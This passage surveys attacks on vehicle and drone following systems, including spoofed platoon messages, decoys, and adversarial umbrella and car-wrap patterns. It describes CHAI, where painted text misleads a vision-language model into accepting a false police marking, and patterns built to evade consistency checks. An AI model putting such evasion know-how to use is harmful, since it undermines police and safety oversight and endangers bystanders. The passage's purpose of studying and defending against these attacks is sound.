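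An attack can also count as "stealthy" and still be detected, because the definition concerns only the long run. If the attack on the rear vehicles begins while the platoon is driving steadily, the direct followers detect it. It can escape notice if it begins while the vehicles are still settling into formation, when the check gives false alarms anyway.

The model's largest omission is a range sensor. In the example above, radar on the third follower would find no vehicle 20 metres ahead, so the attacker would need to put a physical decoy there as well. Eslami and Pirani also suggest that such an attack could send whole fleets onto the wrong highway, but their model cannot show this because it describes only movement along a road, without steering. The model does show that a follower is badly exposed if it relies on messages alone and uses those same messages to check for tampering.

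### Giving sensors priority over messages

The system that Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2024 avoids much of this problem. Each follower measures the position and speed of the vehicle ahead with its own sensors, and uses radio only to learn that vehicle's acceleration. The controller uses the current gap and speeds to limit how much a message can change the follower's speed. Lyons and colleagues prove that the follower will not hit the vehicle ahead even if it never detects that the messages are false.

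If the follower detects a false message, it switches to ordinary cruise control, using only its sensors. The vehicles then rearrange the platoon to isolate the compromised one. Lyons and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on four small robot cars with lidar. Their proof assumes that the sensors are reliable and, for simplicity, that all the vehicles can brake equally hard.

This protects the follower against a crash, but not against following a decoy. Lidar measures the distance to a decoy as accurately as the distance to the leader. If a decoy cut in, the system would keep a safe gap behind it.

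Other schemes give each vehicle a trust score. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) simulates two five-vehicle platoons that merge while three malicious vehicles send false values. Each vehicle receives repeated trust ratings of the others between 0 and 1. From the distributions used, honest vehicles average 0.60 and malicious ones 0.43, so the vehicles need many ratings to tell them apart reliably. In an older method, vehicles wait for a fixed time before using any messages, but a short wait lets in false data and a long one delays the merger. The simulation generates the ratings at random, so it tests how vehicles can use trust ratings but not how they would obtain them.

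In *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026), an automated truck's trust in the human driver ahead is a score based on how that person drives, not on who they are. The truck leaves a larger gap as the score falls. An impostor who drove smoothly would presumably score well.

### Proof-of-Following

A digital certificate identifies the sender of a message but not their location, so someone with a valid certificate could claim to be driving behind a platoon while sitting at home, and could join several platoons at once. Xu and colleagues designed Proof-of-Following to prevent this. A vehicle that wants to join (the candidate) must show the platoon's last vehicle (the verifier) that it is driving close by.

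The proof uses signals from mobile phone masts. Hills and buildings make these signals stronger or weaker along a road, and two vehicles close together experience nearly the same changes. On average, the correlation between their measurements falls with the distance d between them:

ρ = e^(−d / d₀)

Xu and colleagues measured a d₀ of about 53 metres on a freeway. By this formula, the correlation is 0.69 at 20 metres and 0.15 at 100 metres. Even at the same spot, the correlation falls within seconds because traffic and other surroundings change, so an old recording of the route is of little use.

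The protocol works as follows:

1. The candidate sends a signed request, and the verifier checks its certificate.
2. The verifier replies with a radio frequency and the times at which to start and stop recording.
3. Both vehicles record the signal strength 20 times a second.
4. The candidate signs and encrypts its recording and sends it to the verifier.
5. The verifier smooths both recordings, divides them into about 20 overlapping pieces and calculates the correlation for each piece.
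6. It accepts the candidate if enough of the pieces pass a threshold.

A full check takes about 200 seconds. Xu and colleagues tested it with real cars, starting on a closed section of freeway at 30 mph for safety. The verifier accepted nearly every candidate at 10 to 40 metres and none beyond 90 metres. Between 40 and 90 metres, it accepted 20% to 40% of candidates, so an attacker at that range would have a fair chance of being accepted.

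They then drove in traffic in Tucson and on an interstate highway. With the full number of comparisons, the verifier accepted the genuine candidate every time. It rejected every attacker who used a recording made 40 or 70 minutes earlier or followed from farther back, at an average of 125 metres in the city and 250 on the highway. Xu and colleagues write that the protocol resists these attacks with "overwhelming probability", but each setting had only 10 to 15 checks, so the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as about one in five even though none occurred.

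The settings also need adjusting to the road. On the highway, the genuine candidate drove about 53 metres behind the verifier. At that distance, it would often have failed on the closed freeway. Xu and colleagues used 30% of the data from each drive to choose the settings and the rest to test them, so the results don't show how well the settings would work on a new road.

An attacker can also pass the check by following for only part of it. Attackers had to stay close for at least half of the check to have any chance of passing, and they always passed if they stayed close for about 70% of it on the highway or 90% in the city. Repeating the check would force them to keep coming back.

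Proof-of-Following establishes that a vehicle is nearby, but not whether it is ahead, behind or in the next lane. It can therefore exclude a distant attacker, but a follower could not use it to determine which of two nearby trucks is its leader.

### Wiggle

Several of the same researchers tried to fix this shortcoming with a second protocol. Dickey, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Wiggle*, have the candidate make small, unpredictable movements that the verifier measures with a sensor pointing straight back. The protocol has five main steps:

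1. The candidate sends a signed request, and the verifier checks its certificate.
2. The verifier chooses a series of random following distances, each with a deadline.
3. It signs the list and encrypts it so that only the candidate can read it.
4. The candidate moves to each distance in turn and then returns to its normal position.
5. The verifier measures the gap at every deadline and accepts the candidate only if every measurement is close enough.

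A distant attacker can read the list but cannot move a vehicle behind the verifier. An unrelated car might happen to be there, and might happen to be at the right distances. Dickey and colleagues show that the chance of this is at most

P ≤ (1/M)ᴷ

for K movements, each chosen from M possible distances. They used 51 distances between 30 and 60 metres. With five movements, the limit is about one in 345 million. The result depends on the verifier choosing at random, and on the car behind it not working with the attacker.

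Dickey and colleagues tested Wiggle only in a driving simulator. At 30 metres per second, each movement added about 10 seconds, so a check took less than a minute. A 3-metre movement changed the candidate's speed by little more than 0.6 metres per second, which passengers would hardly notice. In the security simulation, an unrelated car never passed a check of more than two movements.

Ordinary traffic caused more trouble. When the verifier slowed from 30 to 27 metres per second during a check, the candidate needed 13.6 seconds for a movement that normally took 7.6, and would have missed the deadline. Dickey and colleagues suggest repeating the movement or recalculating the deadline. The published tests did not measure the effects of slopes, sensor errors or other drivers, all of which real roads would add.

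### How a follower could verify its leader

Both protocols protect a platoon from a false follower. A convoy follower at risk of a target switch instead needs proof that the vehicle directly ahead is its leader. Xu and colleagues note that their protocol doesn't give the candidate this proof, and that a candidate could be tricked into joining a verifier it isn't following.

Dickey and colleagues describe an attack that Wiggle does not prevent. A candidate vehicle drives behind a platoon without knowing the identity of the platoon's last vehicle. An impostor elsewhere blocks the candidate's request to join and answers as the platoon's representative. The impostor also asks the real verifier for admission, receives a list of movements to perform, and passes it to the candidate. The candidate performs them. The real verifier detects a vehicle moving exactly as requested, so it admits the impostor.

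Dickey and colleagues treat this mainly as a way for the impostor to enter the platoon, but it also endangers the candidate. The candidate has made movements for a supposed representative that may be miles away. Its radio is connected to that impostor while its sensors detect another vehicle, and it may go on to accept the impostor's messages about speed and braking.

The first change would be to give the follower its leader's digital identity in advance, so that it would reject a list signed by anyone else and the attack would fail. A military convoy could exchange these identities before departure, but trucks that meet by chance on a motorway could not. A general certificate would show them only that the other vehicle is registered.

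Knowing the leader's identity would not prove that the leader is the vehicle ahead, so the follower would also have to test that vehicle. It could send the leader an encrypted list of small movements to make, then measure the movements of the vehicle ahead with its forward sensor. This reverses the roles in Wiggle, but each change in the leader's speed would affect the whole convoy.

Having the follower make the movements would probably be easier. The follower would choose them secretly, and the leader would measure the gap behind it and send back a signed report. If the report matched the movements, the leader would be the vehicle directly ahead, or at least a vehicle with something behind it that moved in the same way. Xu and colleagues proposed a similar test, in which the vehicle in front moves and the candidate reports the changes, but they did not carry it out.

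A decoy driving between the real leader and the follower could try to defeat either version by measuring the follower's changing gap and reproducing it behind the leader. Its movements would lag slightly, so the defence would depend on how precisely the vehicles measured time and distance. Wiggle's calculation does not cover this case, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't control the vehicle in between.

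Two vehicles can also use Proof-of-Following to verify each other. Xu and colleagues propose that each vehicle first send a sealed version of its recording, which it cannot change, and reveal the contents only after a delay. An impostor who waits to see one vehicle's recording is too late to submit it to the other. This stops a distant impostor from posing as the leader. But a decoy directly ahead could still go unnoticed if the real leader were just in front of it, because the two would be close enough to share the same radio conditions.

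A follower would need to repeat any such check after a junction, a lost signal or another vehicle cutting in. The length of the checks is a serious limitation. At 30 metres per second, a convoy covers up to 1.8 kilometres during a one-minute Wiggle check and about 6 kilometres during Proof-of-Following. A decoy could lead the follower off at an exit well before either check finished. The follower would therefore also need a faster way to detect that the vehicle ahead had changed.

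A drone could use the same idea to follow a patrol car. It would radio the car a random instruction, such as to change speed briefly or flash its lights in a pattern, and check whether the car in its tracking box responded. The decoy with the false police marking could not read an encrypted instruction, but it might copy a response it could see.

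## What is known from police and convoy use

Police in the United States can buy drones that follow a car without a pilot steering them. The makers describe these functions in some detail, but there is little public evidence of how often officers use them in a pursuit.

### How police drones select a car

Flock Safety, best known for roadside cameras that read number plates, announced a drone function called Vehicle Follow in October 2025. According to *Flock Aerodome Software Updates* (2025), a single click makes the drone and its camera follow a vehicle, matching its speed and direction. The drone stays behind the vehicle to keep the plate in view, and the software predicts the vehicle's path when buildings or trees hide it. Skydio added its Shadow function, which also starts with a click, to the operator's manual for the X10 drone in March 2026.

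Both functions therefore begin when a person clicks on a car. Neither company describes a drone that compares cars with a written description, as CloudTrack does, so a false police marking would have to deceive the person who clicks. Flock's function starts this way even though the company gives an example in which a drone "spots" a vehicle that matches a child-abduction alert, which could suggest automatic recognition.

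A car's description matters more earlier, when police use fixed cameras to look for it. Flock says its cameras can identify vehicles by make, model, colour, body style, damage, roof racks and decals, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*. A false marking might make such a search return the wrong car, but the tests of CHAI's police marking did not cover this.

When a Flock camera detects the plate of a stolen vehicle, it sends the location and a picture to the drone system. Flock Safety explains that the operator can then launch a drone with one click and compare the picture with the car that the drone finds. In its sales material, the company also claims that drones can launch automatically after an alert. Somebody may still have to select the car once the drone arrives.

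None of these documents requires an officer to confirm that a car is the right one before the drone follows it. In Flock's child-abduction example, the drone is already following the vehicle while the operator confirms the plate. Skydio makes the operator responsible for safe flight and for watching the airspace, which is different from checking that the drone has the right car. Police departments may have stricter rules.

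When the operator of a Flock drone zooms in on a license plate during a flight, the software compares it with lists of wanted vehicles and reports any match. This could help reveal a target switch, because a plate identifies a car independently of the tracker. But Flock describes a search for wanted cars, not a comparison with the plate the drone saw earlier in the same pursuit. If the tracker switched from a stolen car to an innocent driver's car, the second plate would match nothing, and a busy operator might not take the lack of an alert as a warning.

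With permission from the aviation regulator, one pilot can control up to four Flock drones at once. Drones the pilot isn't actively flying can hover or follow automated flight paths. Flock does not say whether one of these drones could keep following a car, which would leave nobody watching for a switch to the wrong vehicle.

### Limits on automatic following

Skydio gives a maximum speed of 45 mph for following. If a suspect drives at 65 mph, the drone falls behind by more than half a kilometre every minute. Zooming in may keep the car in view for a while, but Skydio warns that tracking can get worse when the target is very far away or very small in the picture. A fast driver may therefore escape this drone without using a pattern or decoy.

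Skydio also advises pilots not to watch a target from directly above, because the software then has more trouble recognising it and may confuse it with something else. A lower angle shows more of a car's distinguishing features, but in traffic it also makes neighbouring cars overlap in the picture, which helped the manoeuvre attacks that Wang and colleagues tested.

Skydio says tracking may also be worse with a thermal camera. Thermal images don't show paint colour, so two cars that look different by day may look much more alike at night.

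### What officers have actually done with drones

Drones have helped police follow suspects in real pursuits. DroneXL reports that police in Spokane flew four Skydio X10 drones on about 400 missions in three weeks, and that in one pursuit a drone tracked the suspects after patrol cars backed off. In Santa Ana, a police drone found a stolen work truck minutes after a patrol lost it. The crew watched two suspects load stolen tools and guided officers to the suspects.

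These reports do not specify whether the drones followed automatically or a pilot steered them. A pilot can follow a car entirely by hand, and CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a practical guide for police agencies, describes programmes in which a remote pilot launches and operates the drone. A pilot steering by hand could still lose a car or mistake it for another, but attacks on the tracking software would have no direct effect.

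The number of police drones is growing quickly. The US Federal Aviation Administration has approved about 1,400 requests to fly drones as first responders since 2018, more than 410 of them under a new process that began in May 2025, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Few of the flights may be pursuits. EFF cites an analysis of the programme in Chula Vista, California, where drones often responded to low-risk calls, such as complaints about loud music.

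Some makers hope that drones will replace car chases. Blake Resnick, who runs the drone maker BRINC, presents its new Guardian drone as an alternative to police helicopters in many situations, and DroneLife (2026) describes how officers could use it to track a suspect's car. In a Motorola Solutions announcement, Resnick lists vehicle pursuits among the operations that Guardian should improve. These sales claims are not evidence that the drone has followed suspects' cars in service.

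### Convoys and road-work vehicles

In the Kratos convoy system, unmanned military vehicles follow a manned lead vehicle by radio. Driverless trucks that protect road-work crews from traffic could follow the crew's vehicle in the same way. The maker's description does not show how many such vehicles are in service or how often they lose the lead vehicle.

The right response to a lost signal depends on where the follower is. Stopping, as ArduPilot's ground vehicles do when their leader changes, is sensible in a field or on a closed site. But a truck stopped on a motorway is a hazard, and a military vehicle that stops may be exposed to attack. An attacker could therefore do harm just by blocking the radio link, without leading the follower to the wrong place.

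The evidence that an attacker could divert part of a convoy comes from models and simulations, such as Eslami and Pirani's study of a false-leader attack. Outsiders would have difficulty learning about operational failures, because armies have good reason not to publish them.

### Wrong cars stopped without any attack

Police have stopped innocent drivers because of errors by fixed plate readers or the officers using them. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, police recently detained a motoring journalist after a camera wrongly flagged his car as stolen. The same article cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars flagged as stolen had been flagged wrongly.

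Even a fairly accurate camera can produce a rate like that, because most passing cars are not stolen. Suppose one car in 1,000 is stolen, and the system flags every stolen car but also flags one in 2,000 of the cars that aren't stolen. Among a million passing cars, it would correctly flag 1,000 and wrongly flag about 500, so about a third of its alerts would be false. Officers therefore need to read the plate themselves and check the record before they stop anyone.

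Searching by a vehicle's description can lead police to the wrong car even when the camera makes no mistake. After a shooting in Detroit in 2024, police searched plate-reader records for every Dodge Charger in the area. They detained the owner of a Charger two miles away, placed her two-year-old son in a police car and impounded her car for three weeks. The shooter's car was missing a fog light and hers was not, according to an EFF account cited in *Flock haters cross political divides to remove error-prone cameras*.

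A reader's comment under Schneier's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026) describes San Diego police searching for a red Alfa Romeo and pursuing the wrong car, much the same error as in the Detroit case. According to the comment, one of the arrested men spent a month in jail, and the men filed claims for $1.5 million each. The comment is unverified, so it is weak evidence.

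These mistakes show that officers sometimes fail to check a detail that would have cleared the driver. A decoy may not need to be a perfect copy if it matches the few features that officers look at. No drone or tracker caused these mistakes, so they are not accidental target switches.

### No known deliberate case

There seems to be no public record of anyone deliberately making a police drone switch from its target to another vehicle. This is some evidence that the method is not a common way to escape. If many suspects used printed patterns or sound devices, police would probably recover some of the equipment, and prosecutors would have a reason to mention it in court.

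The absence of known cases is much weaker evidence against rare or simple attacks. A driver who makes the drone switch cars by changing speed beside a similar one leaves no equipment behind, and the operator may take the switch for an ordinary software error. If the drone follows the wrong car until that car parks, the operator may never learn where the switch happened.

An operator who notices the failure might not describe it in a public document. In *Police Are Hiding Their Use of Flock Surveillance Cameras*, Schneier (2026) quotes a policy from Wapello County, Iowa, that tells officers not to mention plate readers in their reports unless absolutely necessary. The policy concerns fixed cameras, but it shows that police records can omit the technology behind a stop. A defence lawyer who doesn't know that a machine selected the car has little reason to ask whether the selection was correct.

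According to Flock Safety, police in Fort Worth log every drone flight, allow launches only for certain kinds of incident and plan a public dashboard. The log would help an investigator find the right video, but someone would still have to watch it to notice that the drone had switched to a different car.

If few successful attacks become public, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none have happened. For example, if one in ten became public and ten suspects had escaped this way, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that no case was publicly known. The actual share that becomes public is unknown. Automatic following is also so new in police work that suspects have had few opportunities to attack it, and many may not know when a drone is following them.

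### A patterned car that a Flock camera missed

The best-known recent attempt to defeat police cameras with a pattern on a car was meant to evade detection. On 7 August 2026, Bill Swearingen, founder of the security company SIXCYBER, showed a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in the pattern at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the car drove past a working Flock camera, which recorded it on video where a person could still have seen it, but the detection software logged nothing.

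Swearingen developed the patterns with a machine-learning model that generated a pattern, tested it against detection software, and adjusted it if the software still found the object underneath. According to TechSpot, he told TechCrunch that he had run about 31 million tests and that the demonstration "proved it was effective".

A later account of the testing was less favourable. The video channel Donut Media, which worked with Swearingen on the car, found that the camera still detected the Yaris when the pattern covered only its body. At times the pattern seemed to have no effect. Carscoops (2026) reports that the camera failed to respond to the car only after the team covered the windows too. Covered windows would make the car unsafe to drive and easy for an officer to spot.

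Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only if its software detects a car with at least 75% confidence. Without the wrap, the confidence was above 90%. Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) describes an independent analysis of another Flock camera, which hackers had taken down before passing its data to *Wired* and *404 Media*. The analysis differs somewhat from Swearingen's account. It indicates that the camera takes dozens of photographs whenever something moves into view. Software on the camera then searches the pictures for vehicles, plates, people and bicycles and crops them, and Flock's servers identify the plate and model.

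If that analysis is right, the wrap probably worked at the detection step, so no image of the car reached the servers for identification. The analysis doesn't explain why the camera failed to detect the number plate, which Swearingen's patterns leave uncovered. The published accounts do not give the number of passes, so it is hard to judge how reliably the wrap works.

Some reports suggest that the patterns can also defeat other police cameras. Swearingen says he has beaten all 11 openly available detection programs he tested, but he told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*) that he is still looking for one pattern that works on many of them at once. Beating all of them with a single pattern would be a much stronger result. None of these reports includes a reply from Flock about the test.

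The test did not involve a following system or a decoy, so it provides no direct evidence about target switches. It might still matter at the start of a pursuit, because an operator using Skydio's Shadow can click only on a vehicle that the software has detected. If a pattern prevented detection, the operator would have to steer by hand. Nobody has reported such a test on a police drone.

A less conspicuous method, a transparent sticker for number plates, comes closer to making police look for the wrong car. Benn Jordan, a journalist, made one that people can read through but plate readers cannot. Depending on the sticker's pattern, the camera either missed the plate or read a wrong number, according to Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025). The wrong number could belong to somebody else, and police might then stop that person for something the driver with the sticker had done.

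### The consequences and the checks that could prevent them

A wrong result from a tracker causes serious harm only if the people and procedures around it also fail.

| Outcome | Possible error in the follower | Check that would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A suspect escapes | It loses the suspect's car or switches to a decoy | The operator does not find the car again, and neither do officers or other cameras |
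| Police stop an uninvolved driver | It accepts a decoy or switches to one | The operator and the officers on the ground do not compare the plate and other details with the original report |
| Somebody captures the drone | It comes too close to its target | The drone has no minimum distance, and the operator does not take control in time |
| A convoy vehicle leaves its route | It follows a false position or a decoy | The crew ahead does not notice the missing vehicle, and no route or distance check stops it |

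A drone's video can endanger an uninvolved driver by making officers more confident in a mistake. They may believe that the drone has watched the same car continuously since the crime. If it switched to another car while a building blocked its view, the later video is clear but shows only the wrong car. Before making a stop, officers could read the plate again and ask the operator whether anything had hidden the target. These checks matter even more if officers expect an armed suspect. Cluley notes that police have already stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after incorrect plate matches.

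Capture seems less likely with a police drone than with the consumer models in the FlyTrap trials. Shadow follows only when the drone is more than about 60 feet (18 metres) above the ground. Even if a pattern made the target look too small, this limit should keep the drone at about twice the 9-metre distance that Xie and colleagues used for a net gun. The protection depends on level ground and on the limit working as Skydio describes, and a person on a roof could be much closer to the drone.

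The crew ahead is the most obvious safeguard if a convoy vehicle goes astray, but they have to be watching. On a road-work site, they may be busy with the work that the follower is there to protect. A follower without a crew has nobody on board to recognise a wrong turn, so it would need a planned route or a limit on how far it may travel from the leader.

People other than suspects also have reasons to resist being followed. Xie and colleagues point out that stalkers can misuse tracking drones, and that a victim who captured one might be able to identify its pilot and recover flight logs as evidence. Jalopnik reports that police officers have used plate readers to stalk their wives. Swearingen began his project after he felt uneasy about attending a protest where cameras might track him.

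The law doesn't necessarily separate these cases by motive. Cluley notes that obscuring a number plate is illegal, but that the law is unsettled on patterned wraps that leave the plate visible. A ban on such patterns could give police a reason to stop a car their cameras had missed, but it would also apply to a driver who wanted to avoid a stalker.

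## Tests of sensor fusion, consistency checks and other defences

The attacks on following systems corrupt different steps, so no single defence covers them all. For example, a filter for false text doesn't protect against a driver who brakes beside a similar car, and improving the motion model won't help the system reject a false police marking. A defence is useful if it relies on information that the attacker can't alter at the same time.

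### Filtering, training and proofs against misleading text

Burbano and colleagues suggest three defences against CHAI but tested none of them. One is a filter that looks for writing in the picture, traces of injected text in the model's answer, or both. Filtering the answer looks promising for CloudTrack, because GPT-4o gave the writing on the sports car as its reason for accepting the car, and a program could easily pick out such answers. But GPT-4o would presumably give the same reason for a genuine patrol car, so the filter could show only that an identification rests on writing and needs other evidence.

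If an officer asks for a red SUV, a filter could erase all writing from the picture and lose very little useful information. Writing helps identify a Santa Cruz patrol car, so for that search the software could query the model twice, with and without the writing, and have a person review any car for which the answer changes. The second query would double the roughly two seconds that CloudTrack's model needs for each candidate.

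Another suggestion is to train models to ignore text in a scene. Burbano and colleagues note that the related work concerns models that generate images, and that its effect on vision-language models is largely unknown. The training would probably need to include examples of the attack. More drone pictures alone would not be enough, because a model can get better at a task and remain just as easy to deceive. A model that ignored all text would also miss genuine signs, and driverless cars already have trouble with road workers holding signs.

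A provable defence would guarantee that no change to a limited area of the picture can alter the answer. Researchers have built such defences for image classifiers, and Burbano and colleagues think they could extend to signs, which also cover a limited area. The patrol-car task poses two problems. CloudTrack crops the picture tightly around each car, so a marking along the side may fill more of the crop than the guarantee covers. The guarantee would also apply to genuine markings, so painting a small, real police marking on an unmarked cruiser couldn't change the answer from "no" to "yes".

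With authentication, a robot accepts instructions only from known senders, so it does not have to judge the text itself. Burbano and colleagues argue that this works in a closed group, such as a household with a smart speaker, but fails on public streets and in disaster zones, where a robot may need to respond to strangers. This objection is weaker for convoys and patrol cars, because their operators know in advance which vehicles belong to the group. A signed radio message could replace the painted marking as evidence of identity, but the follower would still need a test such as Wiggle to link the message to the vehicle it detects.

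Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical state, its surroundings and its mission. The same principle could apply to a false marking. Suppose a patrol car reported its position one minute ago, and the drone now finds a car with the right marking three kilometres away. The patrol car would have had to average 180 km/h to get there, so the drone has good reason to doubt the match even if the marking looks genuine.

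### Checks for implausible movement

Objects in a video normally change position and shape gradually, in ways typical of their type. Consistency checks raise an alarm when a tracked object changes in any other way. Xie and colleagues tested three of these checks, which other researchers had built to protect the vision software of autonomous vehicles, against the umbrella attack that draws a drone closer.

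PercepGuard feeds the tracker's last ten boxes to a small neural network, which estimates what type of object would produce them. A pedestrian usually has a tall, narrow box, for example, while a car seen from the side has a wide one. If the drone is following a pedestrian and the network gives any other answer, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

VOGUES adds an object detector and a pose estimator, which locates the joints of the body. The detector must find a person in roughly the same place as the tracker's box, with an overlap score of at least 0.5, and the pose estimator must find a figure that moves like a human.

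VisionGuard monitors the drone's own movement instead of the picture. It predicts the drone's next speed from its recent speeds and raises an alarm if the actual speed differs too much from the prediction.

Xie and colleagues then designed umbrella patterns to pass the checks while fooling the tracker. Against PercepGuard, they made the shrunken box keep the proportions of a person. Against VOGUES, they designed each pattern to fool the tracker, the detector and the pose estimator together, so that all three would find a small figure in the same part of the umbrella. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers.

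| What the drone's camera films | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| A person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| A person with an ordinary umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| An umbrella with a FlyTrap pattern | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| An umbrella with a pattern designed to evade the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The new patterns made PercepGuard almost useless. The result for VOGUES is less clear, because VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time. Xie and colleagues count this as a success for the attack because an ordinary umbrella caused more alarms, and a drone that stopped for every umbrella couldn't work in the rain. On a dry day, however, those alarms might be useful to an operator. With one of the four trackers, the evasive pattern set off VOGUES slightly more often than an ordinary umbrella did (77.9% against 75.6%). Xie and colleagues also had to rebuild the part of VOGUES that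 judges human movement, because the designers had not released that part, so the original might perform differently.

Evading the checks made the attack only a little less effective. Against MixFormer, the tracker that the patterns deceived most easily, FlyTrap's average score in the video tests fell from 78.7% to 76.8% with the constraint used to evade PercepGuard, and to 69.4% with the one used to evade VOGUES.

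In a flight simulator, VisionGuard did not detect the FlyTrap attack at any alarm setting, even those so sensitive that normal following set it off. VisionGuard was designed to detect attacks that work in some frames and fail in others, which would make a vehicle move erratically. FlyTrap shrinks the box steadily, so the drone moves as it would if its target were walking away. The test used only one attack sequence, about 13 seconds long and in a straight line, so it is weak evidence of how often VisionGuard would fail. But the explanation is convincing, because the drone's speed alone can't show whether the target moved.

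These results assume an attacker who knows both the tracker and the check in detail. The tests of PercepGuard and VOGUES used recorded video, and Xie and colleagues did not try the evasive patterns on commercial drones. The umbrella that deceived those drones was designed with a simpler method that ignored consistency checks. A check might therefore still catch an attacker who doesn't know about it.

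Even a check that resisted FlyTrap might miss a target switch. PercepGuard and VOGUES test whether the tracked object behaves like a person or a car, but not whether it is still the same object. If a tracker moves from one car to another, its boxes still look like a car's, except perhaps in the few frames around the switch. AdvTraj, the attack that uses movement alone, creates no false boxes, so a search for them would find nothing. Several members of the AdvTraj team had earlier helped build PercepGuard and VOGUES. Wang and colleagues say such checks may catch attacks that scatter false boxes around a target, but they propose other remedies for their own attack.

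### Changes to the tracker and the camera

AdvTraj works because most trackers assume steady motion. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the standard Kalman filter with a method that can represent more complicated movement, such as a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about an object's position. They also suggest fitting the motion model to the attacker's manoeuvres, but warn that this could make the tracker worse in normal traffic.

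A looser motion model reduces target losses but can also allow more target switches. For example, if a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared for three-quarters of a second while a lorry hides it, it ends up 2.25 metres behind its predicted position. A tracker that allows for this error will find the car again, but it will also accept another car at the same distance from the predicted position.

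The trade-off may not be severe. StrongSORT, which resisted the manoeuvres best in the real trials, also scored highest of the six trackers on a standard test of keeping identities correct without an attacker (82.3, against 76.9 for SORT). But it was the slowest and often lost its target. Wang and colleagues credit its modified Kalman filter and its smoothing over of short gaps, but they did not test these parts separately.

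Other ways of strengthening trackers are less developed. Provable defences and training on attack examples have mostly been applied to software that classifies images, and Xie and colleagues know of neither for single-object trackers. Compressing or otherwise altering each frame before the tracker receives it does little against patterns designed to survive many such changes. One earlier defence cleans up images specifically for trackers, but it needs repeated calculations for every frame. Xie and colleagues consider it too slow for a drone, which is more likely to lose its target if its tracker runs slowly.

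The most direct defence against Banshee, the attack that uses sound to turn the camera, is to shield the gyroscope from the sound. Li and colleagues list acoustic foam and metal-fibre fabric as options, but these add weight and cost, and a strong enough sound may still get through. Reading the gyroscope at irregular intervals would also make the false rotation harder to control, but manufacturers would have to change the sensor's electronics.

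Raising the camera's frame rate is a simpler defence. If the sound turns the camera at 30 degrees per second, the view shifts by one degree between frames at 30 frames per second, but by only half a degree at 60. In simulation, the attack was less successful at 60 frames per second, especially against trackers that compare appearances. However, the drone's computer must process twice as many frames.

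Correcting for camera movement seems less reliable. Li and colleagues write that it can reduce the attack's success, partly because the tracker then loses its target instead of switching to the decoy. But in their main simulations, UCMCTrack, which makes this correction, switched to the decoy more often than the simpler SORT. The two trackers also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

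Li and colleagues think comparing the camera's movement with the gyroscope's readings is more promising. Software can estimate how the camera is turning from the way the whole picture shifts, a method called visual odometry. During the attack, the gimbal turns the camera to cancel a rotation that isn't happening, so the picture shows a movement that doesn't match the gyroscope's readings. The check needs no new hardware, so a manufacturer could add it in a software update. An attacker might evade it by also falsifying the visual estimate, but that would be much harder than playing a sound. Li and colleagues did not build or test the check. It would not detect a false label or a deceptive manoeuvre, because neither disturbs the gyroscope.

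### Recognising the same vehicle again

Re-identification checks whether the object in the box is the same individual as before, which the movement checks do not test. Wang and colleagues' trials with real pedestrians give some idea of how much it helps. For the three trackers that use re-identification, the table shows how often the manoeuvres transferred an ID number between two people, first when they wore similar clothes and then when one wore black and the other white.

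| Tracker | Rooftop camera | Car stopped at a crossing | Car driving alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% → 22.5% | 30% → 32.5% | 45% → 20% |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% → 5% | 37.5% → 17.5% | 20% → 0% |
| StrongSORT | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 15% → 0% |

Trackers usually did better when the two people wore different clothes, but Deep OC-SORT gained nothing at the crossing, where the people overlapped more and the tracker could store a mixture of their appearances. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend stricter rules for when a tracker updates its stored appearance. For example, a tracker could stop updating while two bounding boxes overlap and keep the appearance it stored before the overlap.

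Re-identification can also make a tracker more likely to confuse vehicles that look alike. In the simulated crossing, where attacker and decoy had the same appearance, the three trackers with re-identification confused them in 74% to 78% of runs, compared with 45% for ByteTrack and 69% for OC-SORT, which don't use it. A suspect in a common white car may therefore have a convincing decoy nearby without needing a special pattern.

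An attacker can also make two different-looking targets match. *advPattern* (2019) demonstrated this with patterns printed on people's clothing. The impersonation reached a rank-1 accuracy of 47.1%, meaning that the recognition software ranked the impersonated person as its best match in nearly half of its searches. The result is old, and it concerns matching people between cameras, not a drone following a car, but it shows that comparing appearances is not an independent safeguard against someone who can alter an appearance.

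For a car, the most useful features are probably those that distinguish it from others of the same model, such as a dent, a roof rack or the number plate. A drone can record these when the operator selects the target and look for them again after an interruption. But its camera may not show them clearly when the tracker has to identify the car, and an attacker can copy or cover some of them.

### What radar, lidar and a second camera add

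Radar and lidar measure where solid objects are, so they can reveal when a tracker's box doesn't surround a real vehicle. In the attacks by Jia and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, the box drifted away from the car. A range sensor pointed at the drifted box would measure the road or the background instead of a vehicle at the expected distance.

A range sensor would also help against FlyTrap. If it measures the distance d directly, the drone can calculate the target's real height:

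H = h × d / f

Here h is the height of the box in the image and f is the camera's focal length. If a person 1.7 metres tall stands 10 metres away and the pattern halves the height of the box, the calculated height drops to 0.85 metres, which suggests that the box no longer surrounds the whole person. Height alone would be an unreliable sign of an attack, because people sometimes crouch, and Xie and colleagues found that crouching behind the umbrella made the attack work better. But a drone that steers by the measured distance would not move closer just because the box shrinks.

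Range sensors measure a decoy as accurately as the true target, so they seldom help to distinguish the two. They may tell a truck from a small car by size, but not two cars of the same model.

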